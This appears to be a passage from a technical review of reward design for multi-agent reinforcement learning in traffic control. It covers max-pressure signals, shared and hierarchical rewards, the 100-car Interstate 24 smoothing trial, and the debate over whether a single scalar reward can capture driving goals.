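Varaiya's proof assumes that queues take up no space, so a car can always enter the next road. Suppose 30 cars are waiting to enter a road that holds ten and is full. The pressure is still 30 − 10 = 20, which may be the highest at the intersection. The light turns green, but no car can move, so the queues stay the same and the controller may choose the same phase again. In the theory, the second queue would keep growing past ten until the pressure disappeared.

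One correction divides each queue by its road's capacity. If the first road holds 60 cars, the pressure becomes 30/60 − 10/10 = −0.5, and the controller prefers another phase. But this gives one car on the ten-car road as much weight as six cars on the 60-car road. In light traffic, a single car on a short side street then gets a green light before five cars on the main road. Jean Gregoire and colleagues pointed out this unfairness in 2015 and proposed a pressure curve that is the same for all roads when they are nearly empty and rises more steeply as a road fills. Nobody has proved that this version is stable when roads have limited space.

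Li and Jabari's 2019 version keeps a guarantee even when space inside the network is limited. It gives more weight to cars near the stop line and, on the next road, to cars near the entrance, where they are most likely to block others. But it assumes unlimited space on the roads leading into the network. Long queues can form there, and in a real city they would block streets outside the model.

Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions on a simulated grid of 64 signals, all with the same rule against sending cars into full roads. Li and Jabari's version had the lowest average delay in most cases. The original version and one that accounts for road space performed almost identically, presumably because the shared rule already prevented the worst blockages. Each version worked best with a different interval between decisions, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a general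 ranking.

Counting even the next road's queue in the reward can be a disadvantage when drivers choose their routes. The theory assumes fixed turning shares, but a driver who meets longer red lights may go another way. According to the review, Smith and Mounce (2024) analyzed a small network with two signals and four routes in which drivers had reached a user equilibrium. Including the downstream queue increased delay at one signal without reducing it at the other. The example is too small to show whether this holds in cities, and ignoring the next road in heavy traffic risks filling it up.

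There is little field evidence. A version based on travel times reduced travel times by about 4% at one intersection in Jerusalem. A related controller at seven intersections in India and Indonesia reduced delay by 12% to 30% on the approaches that improved most, but it did not account for downstream traffic. These trials are too small to test a guarantee about a network, though they show that local measurements can improve an intersection.

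### Pressure as a reward

Researchers have also used pressure to train traffic signals by reinforcement learning. PressLight (2019) introduced a reward based on it, and MPLight (2020) extended the approach to large networks by letting many signals share one policy. The usual reward is minus the size of the difference between the upstream and downstream queues, so a signal gets the highest reward when the queues are equal.

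A reward based on pressure measures the difference between queues, which is not how max pressure's success is measured. Queues of 20 cars on both sides of a signal get the same reward as two empty roads, because the difference is zero in both cases. The max-pressure rule doesn't have this problem because it uses pressure only to compare phases, and its proof shows separately that queues stay bounded.

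A learned policy may also choose a phase that doesn't have the highest pressure, so Al Asif and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not carry over automatically, even if the policy learned from a pressure reward. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the rule and letting a program learn only part of the controller. In one 2024 system, pressure determines the order of the phases and a learned policy sets their length. Zhu and Tan (2026) preserve the guarantee while letting a program adjust how the controller combines several kinds of pressure.

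### Discounting by distance

A signal can also receive its neighbors' rewards, with less weight the farther away they are. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, introduced a *spatial discount factor* for this purpose:

reward of signal i = sum over all signals j of α^d(i,j) × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is signal j's own reward, and d(i,j) is the smallest number of road links between signals i and j. Only signal i's own reward is included if the discount factor α is 0, and all signals' rewards are weighted equally if α is 1. This works like discounting over time, with road links in place of time steps.

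Suppose three signals stand in a row, and a longer green at the first improves its own reward by 10. The extra cars then reduce the second signal's reward by 8 and the third's by 6. The longer green makes the total worse by 4, but the first signal receives

10 − 8α − 6α²

| Distance weight α | Reward for the longer green |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10 |
| 0.5 | +4.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −4 |

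The choice reverses when α passes about 0.79. Below that, the signal gains by making traffic worse overall. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a reward that counts only adjacent signals, weighting their immediate rewards by a factor between 0 and 1. On this row of signals, even a factor of 1 would leave the harmful choice in place, because 10 − 8 is still positive.

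Discounting makes the problem harder because the extra cars take time to reach the other signals. Suppose they arrive after one and two minutes, each time step lasts five seconds, and γ is 0.99. The losses then shrink to about 7.1 and 4.7 before the distance weight α is applied, and α must exceed 0.89 to reverse the choice. A designer who sets α without considering γ can easily underestimate how quickly distant effects disappear from the reward.

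If time were not discounted, a value of 1 would always rank the choices in this example correctly. But it makes the reward hard to learn from, for the same reason that motivated difference rewards. Chu and colleagues found that the global return is difficult to estimate from local traffic, even when a signal also knows its neighbors' recent policies.

On a large square grid, the noise grows quickly with α because there are more signals at each greater distance: four are one link away, eight are two links away and twelve are three links away. With α = 0.5, all the other signals together have eight times the weight of the signal itself. With α = 0.79, they have about 72 times its weight, so the signal's own traffic makes up little more than 1% of the reward. So although α = 0.79 corrects the choice on the row of three, it could make learning very slow on a grid.

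Chu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid and a simulated network of Monaco, where it did better than independent learners. But the method also gave each learner information about its neighbors' policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the spatially discounted reward.

Distance is also only a rough guide to influence. A signal two links down a busy main road may matter more than one around the corner on a quiet street. *Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (2020) therefore uses a method that learns how much each neighboring signal matters and passes on future changes in their rewards so that effects farther away still count.

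### Mixing one's own reward with the neighbors'

For cars, designers often describe the balance as an angle. Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how much people care about their own outcome and other people's. The corresponding reward for a car is

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × neighbors' average reward

At φ = 0°, only the car's own reward counts. At 45°, its own reward and its neighbors' average reward count equally, and at 90°, only the neighbors' average counts. A negative angle rewards the car for lowering that average.

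When a reward gives a car's own delay the same weight as the average delay of several neighbors, each neighbor counts for less than the car does. In the motorway merge, waiting delays the merging car by three seconds, while taking the short gap delays each of five followers by two seconds. At 45°, where the two weights are equal, the car takes the short gap because three seconds exceeds the average of two, even though the followers lose ten seconds in total. It waits only when the angle exceeds about 56°. If the reward added up the followers' delays instead, 17° would be enough. The appropriate angle therefore depends on how many neighbors the average includes.

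A program can learn the angle instead, as in coordinated policy optimization (CoPO), which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2021. CoPO has two nested steps. Each car first improves its policy using the mixed reward for a given angle. The program then estimates how a slightly different angle would have changed that improvement, and moves the angle in the direction that raises the average reward of all cars. The cars still learn from nearby rewards, which are less noisy, while the global objective determines how much those rewards count.

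In simulated intersections, roundabouts and other crowded places, more cars reached their destinations with CoPO than when each car learned only from its own reward. CoPO can correct how much weight a car gives to other cars' rewards, but its global objective is built from the same individual rewards, so it can't correct a flaw they all share.

Simpler reward sharing can also help. Orłowski (2023), in *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving*, trained a single policy to drive groups of cars through bottlenecks and crossroads. Rewarding each car for both its own and the group's performance improved the group's results and sped up training. Shared rewards therefore don't always slow learning, at least when the group is small enough for one car's actions to visibly affect its performance.

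### Six rewards for a routing fleet

Mixing rewards had much less effect when several hundred cars chose routes. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, who each chose one of three routes every day. After 1,000 days, the researchers replaced 377 drivers with automated cars that learned by trial and error. The remaining human drivers kept their habits for the next 3,000 days, then resumed learning for 2,000 more.

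The table shows how travel times changed from the end of the first period to the end of the last, averaged over three runs.

| Fleet reward | What each automated car minimizes | Automated cars | Human drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Social | Half its own time plus half everyone's average | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Collaborative | Half its own time plus half the fleet's average | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
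| Competitive | Twice its own time minus the human average | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | Minus the human average | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The first four rewards had almost the same result. The automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Psarou and colleagues found the same pattern in Ingolstadt.

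The social reward did little for human drivers, probably because it uses an average. Each car's average covers trips within five minutes of its own departure, or roughly 200 cars if departures were spread evenly over the hour. Suppose a route saves the car ten seconds but delays the others by 30 seconds in total. The car's own half of the reward improves by five seconds, while the shared half gets worse by only 0.05 seconds. The total delay to the others would have to exceed half an hour before the car chose another route.

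The altruistic reward has the right objective, apart from the time window, yet total travel time rose by 7%. Human drivers' trips became 0.27% shorter, while trips in the automated cars became almost a quarter longer. Akman and colleagues attribute the result to how hard this behavior is to learn. The arithmetic is consistent with that, since a choice that saves drivers ten seconds in total changes the average by just 0.05 seconds, much less than the average can vary when hundreds of other cars change routes. By the end, the automated cars rarely chose at random, so they had settled on poor routes.

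The malicious cars harmed human drivers, but they harmed their own passengers far more. These cars often took the longest route, which has priority at a busy intersection, so queues could build up on the roads that had to give way. A company would have little commercial reason to copy this behavior. The selfish reward is the more realistic concern because it benefits the fleet's passengers and lowers the town's average travel time, but leaves human drivers slightly worse off.

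These results come from one small town with a few fixed routes, and the first four rewards differ too little to rank after three runs. The averages also hide that human drivers lost time between some origins and destinations but lost none, or even saved time, between others. In a reward that includes the human average, a minute lost on one trip cancels a minute gained on another.

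## Separate objectives at separate levels of control

The altruistic cars in Csömör had nearly the right objective but could not learn from it, because each car barely affected the average. In a *hierarchical* design, an upper level receives a reward based on the whole road's performance and sets a target for each car, such as a speed. Each car receives a reward for meeting its target, which its own actions can affect within seconds.

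Splitting the problem also leaves the upper level fewer choices. According to *Cooperative Cruising* (2024), a single program can smooth traffic on a one-lane road when as few as 10% of the cars are automated, but learning becomes infeasible when one program has to control many vehicles individually. If 100 cars can each drive at one of five speeds, the program has 5¹⁰⁰ combinations to choose from, a number with 70 digits. If it instead picks one of five speeds for each half mile of a four-mile road, it has 390,625.

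### Managers and workers

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such a system in 1993 and called it *feudal reinforcement learning*. Managers at each level set tasks for the level below, and only the lowest level acts directly. The system follows two rules.

Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a worker for completing its task, whether or not the task helped the manager. Suppose a manager sends a car into the left lane, which turns out to be jammed. The car still gets its full reward for changing lanes, and the manager gets a poor score. If the car had failed to change lanes and saved time by luck, it would have received no reward. Workers can therefore learn to complete tasks before their manager has learned to choose useful ones.

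Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the information it needs for its own decisions. A manager that sets speeds for half-mile stretches doesn't need data on how hard each car is braking, and a car can follow an instruction to slow down without being given the reason. In Dayan and Hinton's simulated maze, the hierarchy explored more efficiently than a learner without levels.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe a feudal system for traffic. The manager's reward measures traffic as a whole, and its goals are changes in each automated car's speed. The worker's reward is

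−|current speed + requested change − next speed|

If a car travelling at 20 m/s has a goal of slowing by 5 m/s and is at 17 m/s one step later, its reward is −2 because it is 2 m/s above the target speed. The manager sets a new goal only after a fixed number of steps. This helps with credit assignment, because a car's action can take hundreds of steps to affect traffic. A manager that sets a goal every 30 steps makes only ten decisions in 300 steps. In simulation, the learned policy opened gaps large enough to keep stop-and-go waves from spreading on a highway.

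### The nearest door

The overall result can be poor even if every level maximizes its own reward. Thomas Dietterich, who developed the MAXQ method for dividing tasks into subtasks, distinguished two standards of optimality. A solution is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other solution with the same division into subtasks earns a higher return on the whole task.

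Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a destination, and it loses one point per step.

| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps remaining | Whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the subtask is to leave the room by either door, the near door scores −3 and the far door −5. The recursively optimal solution takes the near door and needs 13 steps, while the hierarchically optimal solution needs only nine by taking the far door. The subtask's reward ends too early, as the short horizon did on the divided motorway.

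The upper level can fix this by passing back its estimate of the remaining journey. If the robot receives that estimate as a final reward when it leaves the room, the near door scores −3 − 10 = −13 and the far door scores −5 − 4 = −9. The estimate can be rough, as long as it favors the far door by more than two points.

The repair makes the subtask harder to reuse. Under the original reward, the robot can learn one policy for leaving the room and use it on every errand. Once the reward includes the remaining journey, the best door depends on the destination. In a building with 20 rooms and 50 destinations, the robot might need 1,000 policies instead of 20, or one policy per room that takes the destination into account and needs practice with many destinations. It also has to relearn how to leave a room if someone blocks a corridor beyond it.

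A designer can often avoid this loss by making each door a separate subtask. The upper level compares 3 + 10 with 5 + 4 and sends the robot to the far door, and both subtasks remain reusable. But this works only if the target specifies everything that matters later. A car that has reached the left lane as ordered may be traveling at 20 or 30 m/s, with plenty of room ahead or almost none, and both affect the rest of the trip.

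### Orders within one car

Rezaee, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, use two learned levels of control in a single car. The upper level decides whether to keep the lane or switch left or right. It gains one point for each step the car spends above a speed threshold, which is higher for lanes farther left, and loses five points for each move to the left. Ignoring discounting, overtaking therefore increases the total reward if it adds more than five steps above the threshold.

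The lower level chooses a path and a speed. It gets a point when the car is in the middle of its assigned path and is either close to the target speed or, if it cannot get past an obstacle within the lane, at a safe following distance. During a lane change, the program keeps shifting the rewarded position toward the new lane, and the car follows.

Some earlier designs gave each order a deadline and penalized the car for missing it. Rezaee and colleagues point out that a short deadline can cause a sharp, unsafe lane change, while a long one can make the car too cautious. In their system, the upper level can change its order at every step, and the lower level can stay in its lane if the target lane is occupied. This relaxes the feudal rule that a worker only has to obey.

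The researchers first trained the lower level on random orders for a million steps. They then trained the upper level for 400,000 steps with the finished lower level, so that the upper level could learn what the car does well and badly. For example, if the car changes lanes slowly in dense traffic, the upper level can learn to order the lane change earlier.

Neither reward includes reaching an exit, and the training road was straight. On the divided motorway, this car could still move into the faster lane and miss its exit. Adding a level of control lengthens the horizon only if that level's reward includes later outcomes.

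### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of a hierarchical design took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, when a consortium called CIRCLES used 100 cars to try to smooth stop-and-go waves. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) gives the dates as November 14 to 18 and describes all the cars as Nissan Rogues. The more detailed *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The cars covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. The system controlled only their speed and following distance, so people still had to steer.

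The upper level was a program on a central server, the Speed Planner. It received average speeds for road segments about half a mile long from the traffic-data company INRIX, and every second the cars sent it their own speeds and positions. It used these data to calculate target speeds along the road, meant to save energy and increase traffic flow. The Speed Planner used conventional optimization, so engineers had written its objective directly.

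A controller in each car combined the target speed with the car's measured speed and, where available, the distance and speed of the car ahead. On the Toyotas, the controller requested an acceleration. On the other two models, it changed the speed and gap settings of the built-in cruise control, which kept the manufacturer's safety features active. The journal version, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), reports that the team tried most combinations of planner, controller and vehicle equipment while preparing for the trial.

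Jang and colleagues trained two kinds of controller by reinforcement learning, both intended to save fuel. The one that adjusted cruise-control settings drove in the trial. For the one that set acceleration directly, the reward at each step was

−c₁ × average fuel use − c₂ × acceleration² − c₃ × (1 if the gap is outside its limits) − c₄ × time gap

The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weights. The fuel average includes the human-driven cars behind the automated one, which an ordinary cruise-control reward leaves out. With 24 followers, as in one of the simulated setups, the automated car is only one of the 25 cars averaged.

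This reward does not include the target speed, so the car, unlike a feudal worker, is not penalized for driving at a different speed. It receives the target for its current position and for points 200 meters, 500 meters and one kilometer ahead, and learns to follow it only when doing so saves fuel or improves another term in the reward.

### Why saving fuel can stop a car

Jang and colleagues ultimately wanted high fuel economy across all vehicles, meaning total miles driven divided by total fuel used. A single reward at the end of each drive would measure this correctly but would be hard to learn from. They therefore penalized fuel use at every step, but warned that the way to use the least energy is to stop.

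Suppose a car driving at 90 km/h covers 15 kilometers in ten minutes and burns a liter of fuel, but burns only a tenth of a liter if it spends those ten minutes standing still with its engine running (the fuel figures are invented but plausible). A reward that only subtracts fuel favors standing still, even though the stopped car's fuel economy is zero. Jang and colleagues argue that adding up fuel use amounts to rewarding fuel economy because they measure fuel use over a fixed length of road. That argument works for cars that reach the end of the road, but not for a car that stops before it.

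The other terms and a set of fixed rules prevent this. If the gap ahead exceeds 120 meters or the distance the car travels in six seconds, whichever is longer, the program overrides the learned policy and makes the car accelerate. When a car is stationary and the one ahead drives away at 20 m/s, the gap reaches 120 meters within about six seconds. The penalty on the time gap would not be enough, because it applies only above 1 m/s and therefore not to a stopped car.

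A milder form of the problem remained in simulation. The team developed one cruise-control policy for low speeds and another for high speeds, and combined them for the trial. The table compares the low-speed policy with the combined one when 4% of cars were automated, using one of the two speed planners the team tested. The changes are relative to a baseline without the team's controllers.

| Simulated traffic | Policy | Fuel per mile | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
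|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed | −6.7% | +14.7% | +8.7% |
| Bottleneck | Combined | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | Low-speed | −18.5% | +2.0% | −1.7% |
| Stop-and-go wave | Combined | −17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
| Free flow | Low-speed | −25.1% | +2.4% | −27.5% |
| Free flow | Combined | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

In a stop-and-go wave, the low-speed policy cut fuel use by almost a fifth with only a small loss of speed. In free-flowing traffic it saved even more fuel, but mainly by slowing everyone from 72 to 52 mph. On a ten-mile trip, each driver would save about a quarter of a liter of fuel but arrive three minutes later, which few drivers would accept. The combined policy lost the fuel saving in free flow but left speeds almost unchanged.

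A score based on fuel alone would have ranked the low-speed policy above the combined one in all three kinds of traffic. The designers did not use the low-speed policy in free-flowing traffic because they also cared about travel time, which the fuel term does not measure.

### What the cars changed on the road

The percentages in the table come from simulations in which a lead car repeated a recorded drive in a single lane. In another such simulation, with 5% automated cars, the controller that set acceleration improved the fuel efficiency of 200 vehicles by 12.7%. The lead car came to a stop, but the automated cars behind it kept moving.

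The evidence from the road is more limited. Hayat and colleagues measured the smoothing effect of one car from this trial. Data from a system that tracks every vehicle on a section of the interstate showed that this car also reduced the differences in speed between vehicles. This result does not show how much fuel 100 cars saved across the whole road, or how much of the improvement came from the central planner.

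The whole fleet's effect is hard to measure because the cars make up a small and changing share of traffic. Suppose each car passes a given point every 40 minutes and 7,000 vehicles an hour use the road in that direction. The 100 cars then make up about 2% of traffic, half the share in the team's simulations. Congestion also varies from morning to morning. Lee and colleagues designed the system so they could choose a controller using data less than 24 hours old. This helps improve the system, but if the controller changes from day to day, the five days of a trial are not repeated tests of the same treatment.

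Simulations suggest that most of the energy saving can come from the cars themselves, without live information from a higher level of control. Jang and colleagues compared a controller that used real-time data about traffic ahead with one that had learned to imitate it using only the car's own sensors. Across ten scenarios, the first saved an average of 16.6% of energy and the second saved 14.5%. In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, cars that used only their own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front reduced average fuel use by 25% when they made up 10% of traffic. A central planner may still help where a driver cannot see the next slowdown.

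Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the team, told Temple University that the cars would make driving steadier and save fuel but would not eliminate congestion.

### Managers and gates for signals

Traffic signals can use a hierarchy too. In 2020 Jinming Ma and Feng Wu divided a road network into regions, each with a learned manager that sets goals for the signals in its region. The managers coordinate with one another, and each signal learns to meet its manager's goals. In simulations of an artificial grid and a real road network, this system outperformed existing learning methods on almost all the usual traffic measures. Part of the gain could come from the regional information each signal receives rather than from the separate rewards.

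An upper level can also leave the signals alone and control only how many cars enter a district, which traffic engineers call *perimeter control*. It works because queues block intersections, so a crowded district can process fewer cars than a half-full one. Suppose a district behaves as in this table.

| Cars inside | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2,520 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,400 | 2,520 |
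| 1,800 | 1,080 |

A district that starts with 1,000 cars can cope with 2,500 arrivals an hour. If an accident leaves 1,800 cars inside, cars leave at less than half the rate they arrive, and the jam keeps growing even though arrivals are below the district's maximum. Holding cars at the boundary until the number inside falls to about 1,000 restores the higher flow.

In 2023 Dimitrios Tsitsokas and colleagues combined perimeter control with max pressure at individual intersections and simulated the result on a large city network. The combination did better than either method alone in both moderate and heavy congestion. Perimeter control limits the total number of cars but doesn't determine which light turns green at each intersection. Max pressure complements it by setting those lights to balance nearby queues, which it can't do by keeping new cars out.

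Vinitsky and colleagues tested a smaller version of entry control at their simulated Bay Bridge bottleneck. Every 30 seconds, a program adjusted the number of cars per hour that it let in:

new inflow = old inflow + K × (target number of cars − number in the bottleneck)

If K is 20 and the bottleneck holds 25 cars when the target is 20, the inflow falls by 100 cars an hour. Traffic lights at the entrance then enforce the inflow through their timing. For an inflow of 1,800 cars an hour across four lanes, they give four seconds of green in every 16, enough for two cars per lane.

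The learned driving policies performed as well as this traffic light, although each car acted on its own. The entry rule did worse when applied to automated cars instead of lights. If 5% of cars are automated, each one that sets off brings an average of 19 human drivers with it. The rule can then admit traffic only in batches of about 20, so it has to keep the inflow lower to avoid a jam.

Any entry control also needs an upper-level objective that counts the cars waiting outside. Otherwise it can leave cars waiting, just as a car was left on the ramp under the average-speed reward.

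### Bad obedience and late orders

A car can meet its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Suppose a car is traveling at 25 m/s and the planner sets a target of 15 m/s to smooth an approaching wave. At the end of each second, the car loses one point for every m/s it is above the target. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it reaches the target in two seconds and loses five points. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it takes ten seconds and loses 45. A reward based only on the target therefore favors hard braking, which can start a new wave behind the car.

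Jang and colleagues include a penalty on acceleration in their reward, which makes gentle braking more attractive. They also avoid the problem by treating the target speed as information and basing the reward on the outcome, fuel use by the car and the vehicles following it. But this loses some of the simplicity of feudal learning, because the car again has to learn how its actions affect the traffic behind it.

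An upper level that works from old data may also send orders that no longer suit the traffic. Lee and colleagues report that the INRIX speeds usually arrive three to five minutes late, and sometimes ten. A wave moving backward along the road at 15 km/h travels 750 meters in three minutes, about the length of one segment in the data. After ten minutes it is 2.5 km from its reported position. A car that slowed only at the reported position would reach the wave before slowing. The Speed Planner therefore used the cars' own reports to try to correct for the delay, and left immediate reactions to the onboard controllers.

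Updating orders more often does not help if the upper level judges them too soon. In Ma and Mehr's 200-minute simulation, the policy resets the gaps between automated cars 20 times. But the main roads in their network are each 240 km long, and every route uses at least two of them. At the model's free-flow speed of 30 m/s, a real car would need almost four and a half hours to drive two of these roads. Traffic in their model crosses long roads much faster than that, so the simulation is weak evidence about how soon such a controller would affect a real network.

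### Drivers who ignore the target

Drivers of the Nashville cars could override the system, for instance by braking. Suppose one car in 25 is automated and each of the 24 human drivers between two such cars amplifies a dip in speed by 10%. A dip of 1 km/h then grows to about 10 km/h before the next automated car can absorb it. If half of the drivers with the system switch it off, the dip passes through 49 human-driven cars and, by the same calculation, grows to more than 100 km/h, so traffic would stop.

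Drivers may be most likely to override the system when it opens a large gap in dense traffic, which is also when smoothing is most useful. If so, an average compliance rate of 50% would overstate how many cars are smoothing traffic at those times.

A planner could learn to allow for this, much as Rezaee and colleagues trained their upper level with the lower level it would command. The training would have to include drivers who ignore orders as often as real drivers do, and in the same situations. A planner trained only with cars that always follow orders might rely on a controlled car to absorb a wave just after its driver has switched the system off.

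## Whether one reward can cover every scale, and who sets it

Splitting control into levels does not settle what the top level's reward should measure. If one formula could weigh everything that matters about driving, from the gap behind a truck to the noise on a side street, engineers could write it once and derive every other reward from it. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives over time. The hypothesis suggests that such a formula for driving exists.

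Gilbert warns designers of automated fleets against relying on it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fleet's reward has to judge driving at very different scales.
2. The scales may disagree about what the best driving is.
3. Drivers follow many norms that nobody has ever specified.
4. Choosing what the reward counts is therefore partly a political decision.

One of his examples is a car that has trouble recognizing street debris. It arrives on time and never crashes, but it sometimes drives over plastic or glass, which damages the car and possibly the road. The company could improve the car's vision, build a tougher chassis or send the car along cleaner streets, which takes longer. It could also work with the city to clear the streets, or to keep homeless people away from the most profitable ones. A reward for arriving quickly without a crash includes the detour's extra travel time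 but not damage to the road or the effect on homeless people, so it can't show which remedy is best.

Gilbert accepts that a single reward works for many well-defined tasks, but he argues that nobody has written down a single formula for driving, even if one exists.

### Putting a price on every effect

A fleet's reward doesn't have to cover every scale if something else, such as a toll, accounts for the rest. Under a marginal-cost toll, each car's reward can be limited to its own trip, because the owner pays for the delay the car causes others. But to set the toll, the city has to judge driving at the scale of the network, which the company would otherwise have to do when designing the reward.

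When each scale has its own reward, it is easy to find cases where the scales disagree. In the motorway merge, adding the delay of the five following cars to the reward reverses the choice. But a reward that adds up the delay of all six cars still gives a single answer, so the conflict shows that the narrower reward left something out and doesn't rule out a complete one.

Knox and colleagues describe driving as a *multiattribute* problem, in which one formula combines many effects, including those on people outside the car. They suggest measuring every effect in money, so that a designer can add them without inventing weights. The score of a drive would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects.

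Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a *value of statistical life*, a price for small reductions in the risk of death, of $11.6 million. A maneuver that lowers the chance of a death by one in ten million is then worth $1.16. If an hour of travel is worth $20, that justifies delaying one passenger by up to about three and a half minutes. The same prices apply to a whole road. Delaying 1,000 drivers by one minute each costs $333 in total, so a maneuver that causes this delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of a death by at least about one in 35,000.

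A price list like this settles conflicts between scales if people accept the prices. Knox and colleagues describe several effects that are hard to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or jail time for the driver, and it also uses police and court resources. A passenger may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if the car was never in danger, and passenger surveys depend on biased self-reports. Adding up the effects can itself be a mistake, for instance if a drive succeeds only when the car both arrives and avoids a collision. Knox and colleagues present the money-based reward as a possible solution and knew of no one who had used it as the objective for automated driving.

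### What a single number requires

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow a fixed policy. The designer gives the car 1 point whenever it does what that policy would do and takes 1 point away otherwise. But this only works if the designer already knows how the car should drive.

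*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from preferences between outcomes. An outcome is a whole sequence of observations and actions, or a lottery over such sequences. The paper proves that a reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold. The driving examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
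|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | A city has no view on whether faster ambulances justify a noisier street |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in circles | Plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | A cap on average traffic past a school |
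| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | No saving of time justifies any added risk of death |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | The next free car should go to whichever district did not get the last one |

The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for ranking gambles by their expected utility. They already guarantee a single number for each outcome, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that happened before it. With the fifth condition, the reward can depend on the latest step alone:

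value of a step and what follows = reward for the step + γ × value of what follows

The factor γ may differ from step to step, but no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. The goal of alternating between districts fails because it requires such a reversal: the south is the better next choice after serving the north, and the north is better after serving the south. The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state, in this case which district got the last car.

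A cap is harder to fix. Suppose a city lets a fleet save as much travel time as it can, as long as it sends an average of no more than 100 extra cars a day past a school.

| Routing plan | Hours saved per day | Extra cars past the school per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 120 |
| C | 0 | 60 |
| A or C, by a coin flip each morning | 5 | 80 |
| B or C, by a coin flip each morning | 10 | 90 |

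A is better than B because B exceeds the cap. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures stay within the cap and the one with B saves more time, so the preference reverses. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

Penalizing the fleet for each extra car doesn't reproduce the cap. The best permitted plan uses B on two mornings out of three and C on the third, which saves 13.3 hours a day with exactly 100 cars. If the penalty per car is equivalent to less than 20 minutes of saved travel, using B every day scores highest but breaks the cap. If the penalty is larger, using C every day scores highest but saves no time. At exactly 20 minutes, every mixture of B and C scores the same, including B every day.

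The completeness condition has a drawback too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that people cannot compare or measure against each other.

None of the five conditions restricts scale, so a goal based on the seconds lost by one car, by fifty or by a whole city can satisfy all of them. The formal results therefore don't support Gilbert's worry that the scales may be irreconcilable. They do pose a problem for caps and absolute priorities, which are common in traffic law.

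### Several objectives or a ranking

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton claimed that intelligence can come from maximizing reward, and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that some good compromises between objectives do not score highest under any set of weights.

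Suppose one routing plan saves drivers in the west of a city 10 minutes and drivers in the east nothing. A second does the reverse, and a third saves both groups 4 minutes. With a weight of w on the west and 1 − w on the east, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two plans always scores at least 5, so the third never scores highest, whatever the weights.

Weighted sums have this problem, but a reward equal to the smaller of the two savings avoids it, giving the plans 0, 0 and 4. The program would then need to keep a running total of each district's savings, because it can't work out the smaller total from the latest step alone.

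The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and his colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. In practice, a list lets a program learn about each objective separately and adapt quickly when the weights change, as they might, in Knox and colleagues' example, with fuel prices. But Knox and colleagues point out that someone often has to choose the weights before the car can drive. Keeping the objectives separate postpones that choice and makes it easier to revise.

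A designer can also rank objectives, so that no improvement in a lower one makes up for a loss in a higher one. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number cannot represent such an ordering in general. A large penalty can imitate it when outcomes are certain. If delay never exceeds 100 minutes, a penalty equal to 101 minutes of delay for each collision always gives priority to avoiding collisions. But a 1% chance of a collision then adds an expected penalty of only 1.01 minutes, so the car would accept that risk to save two minutes.

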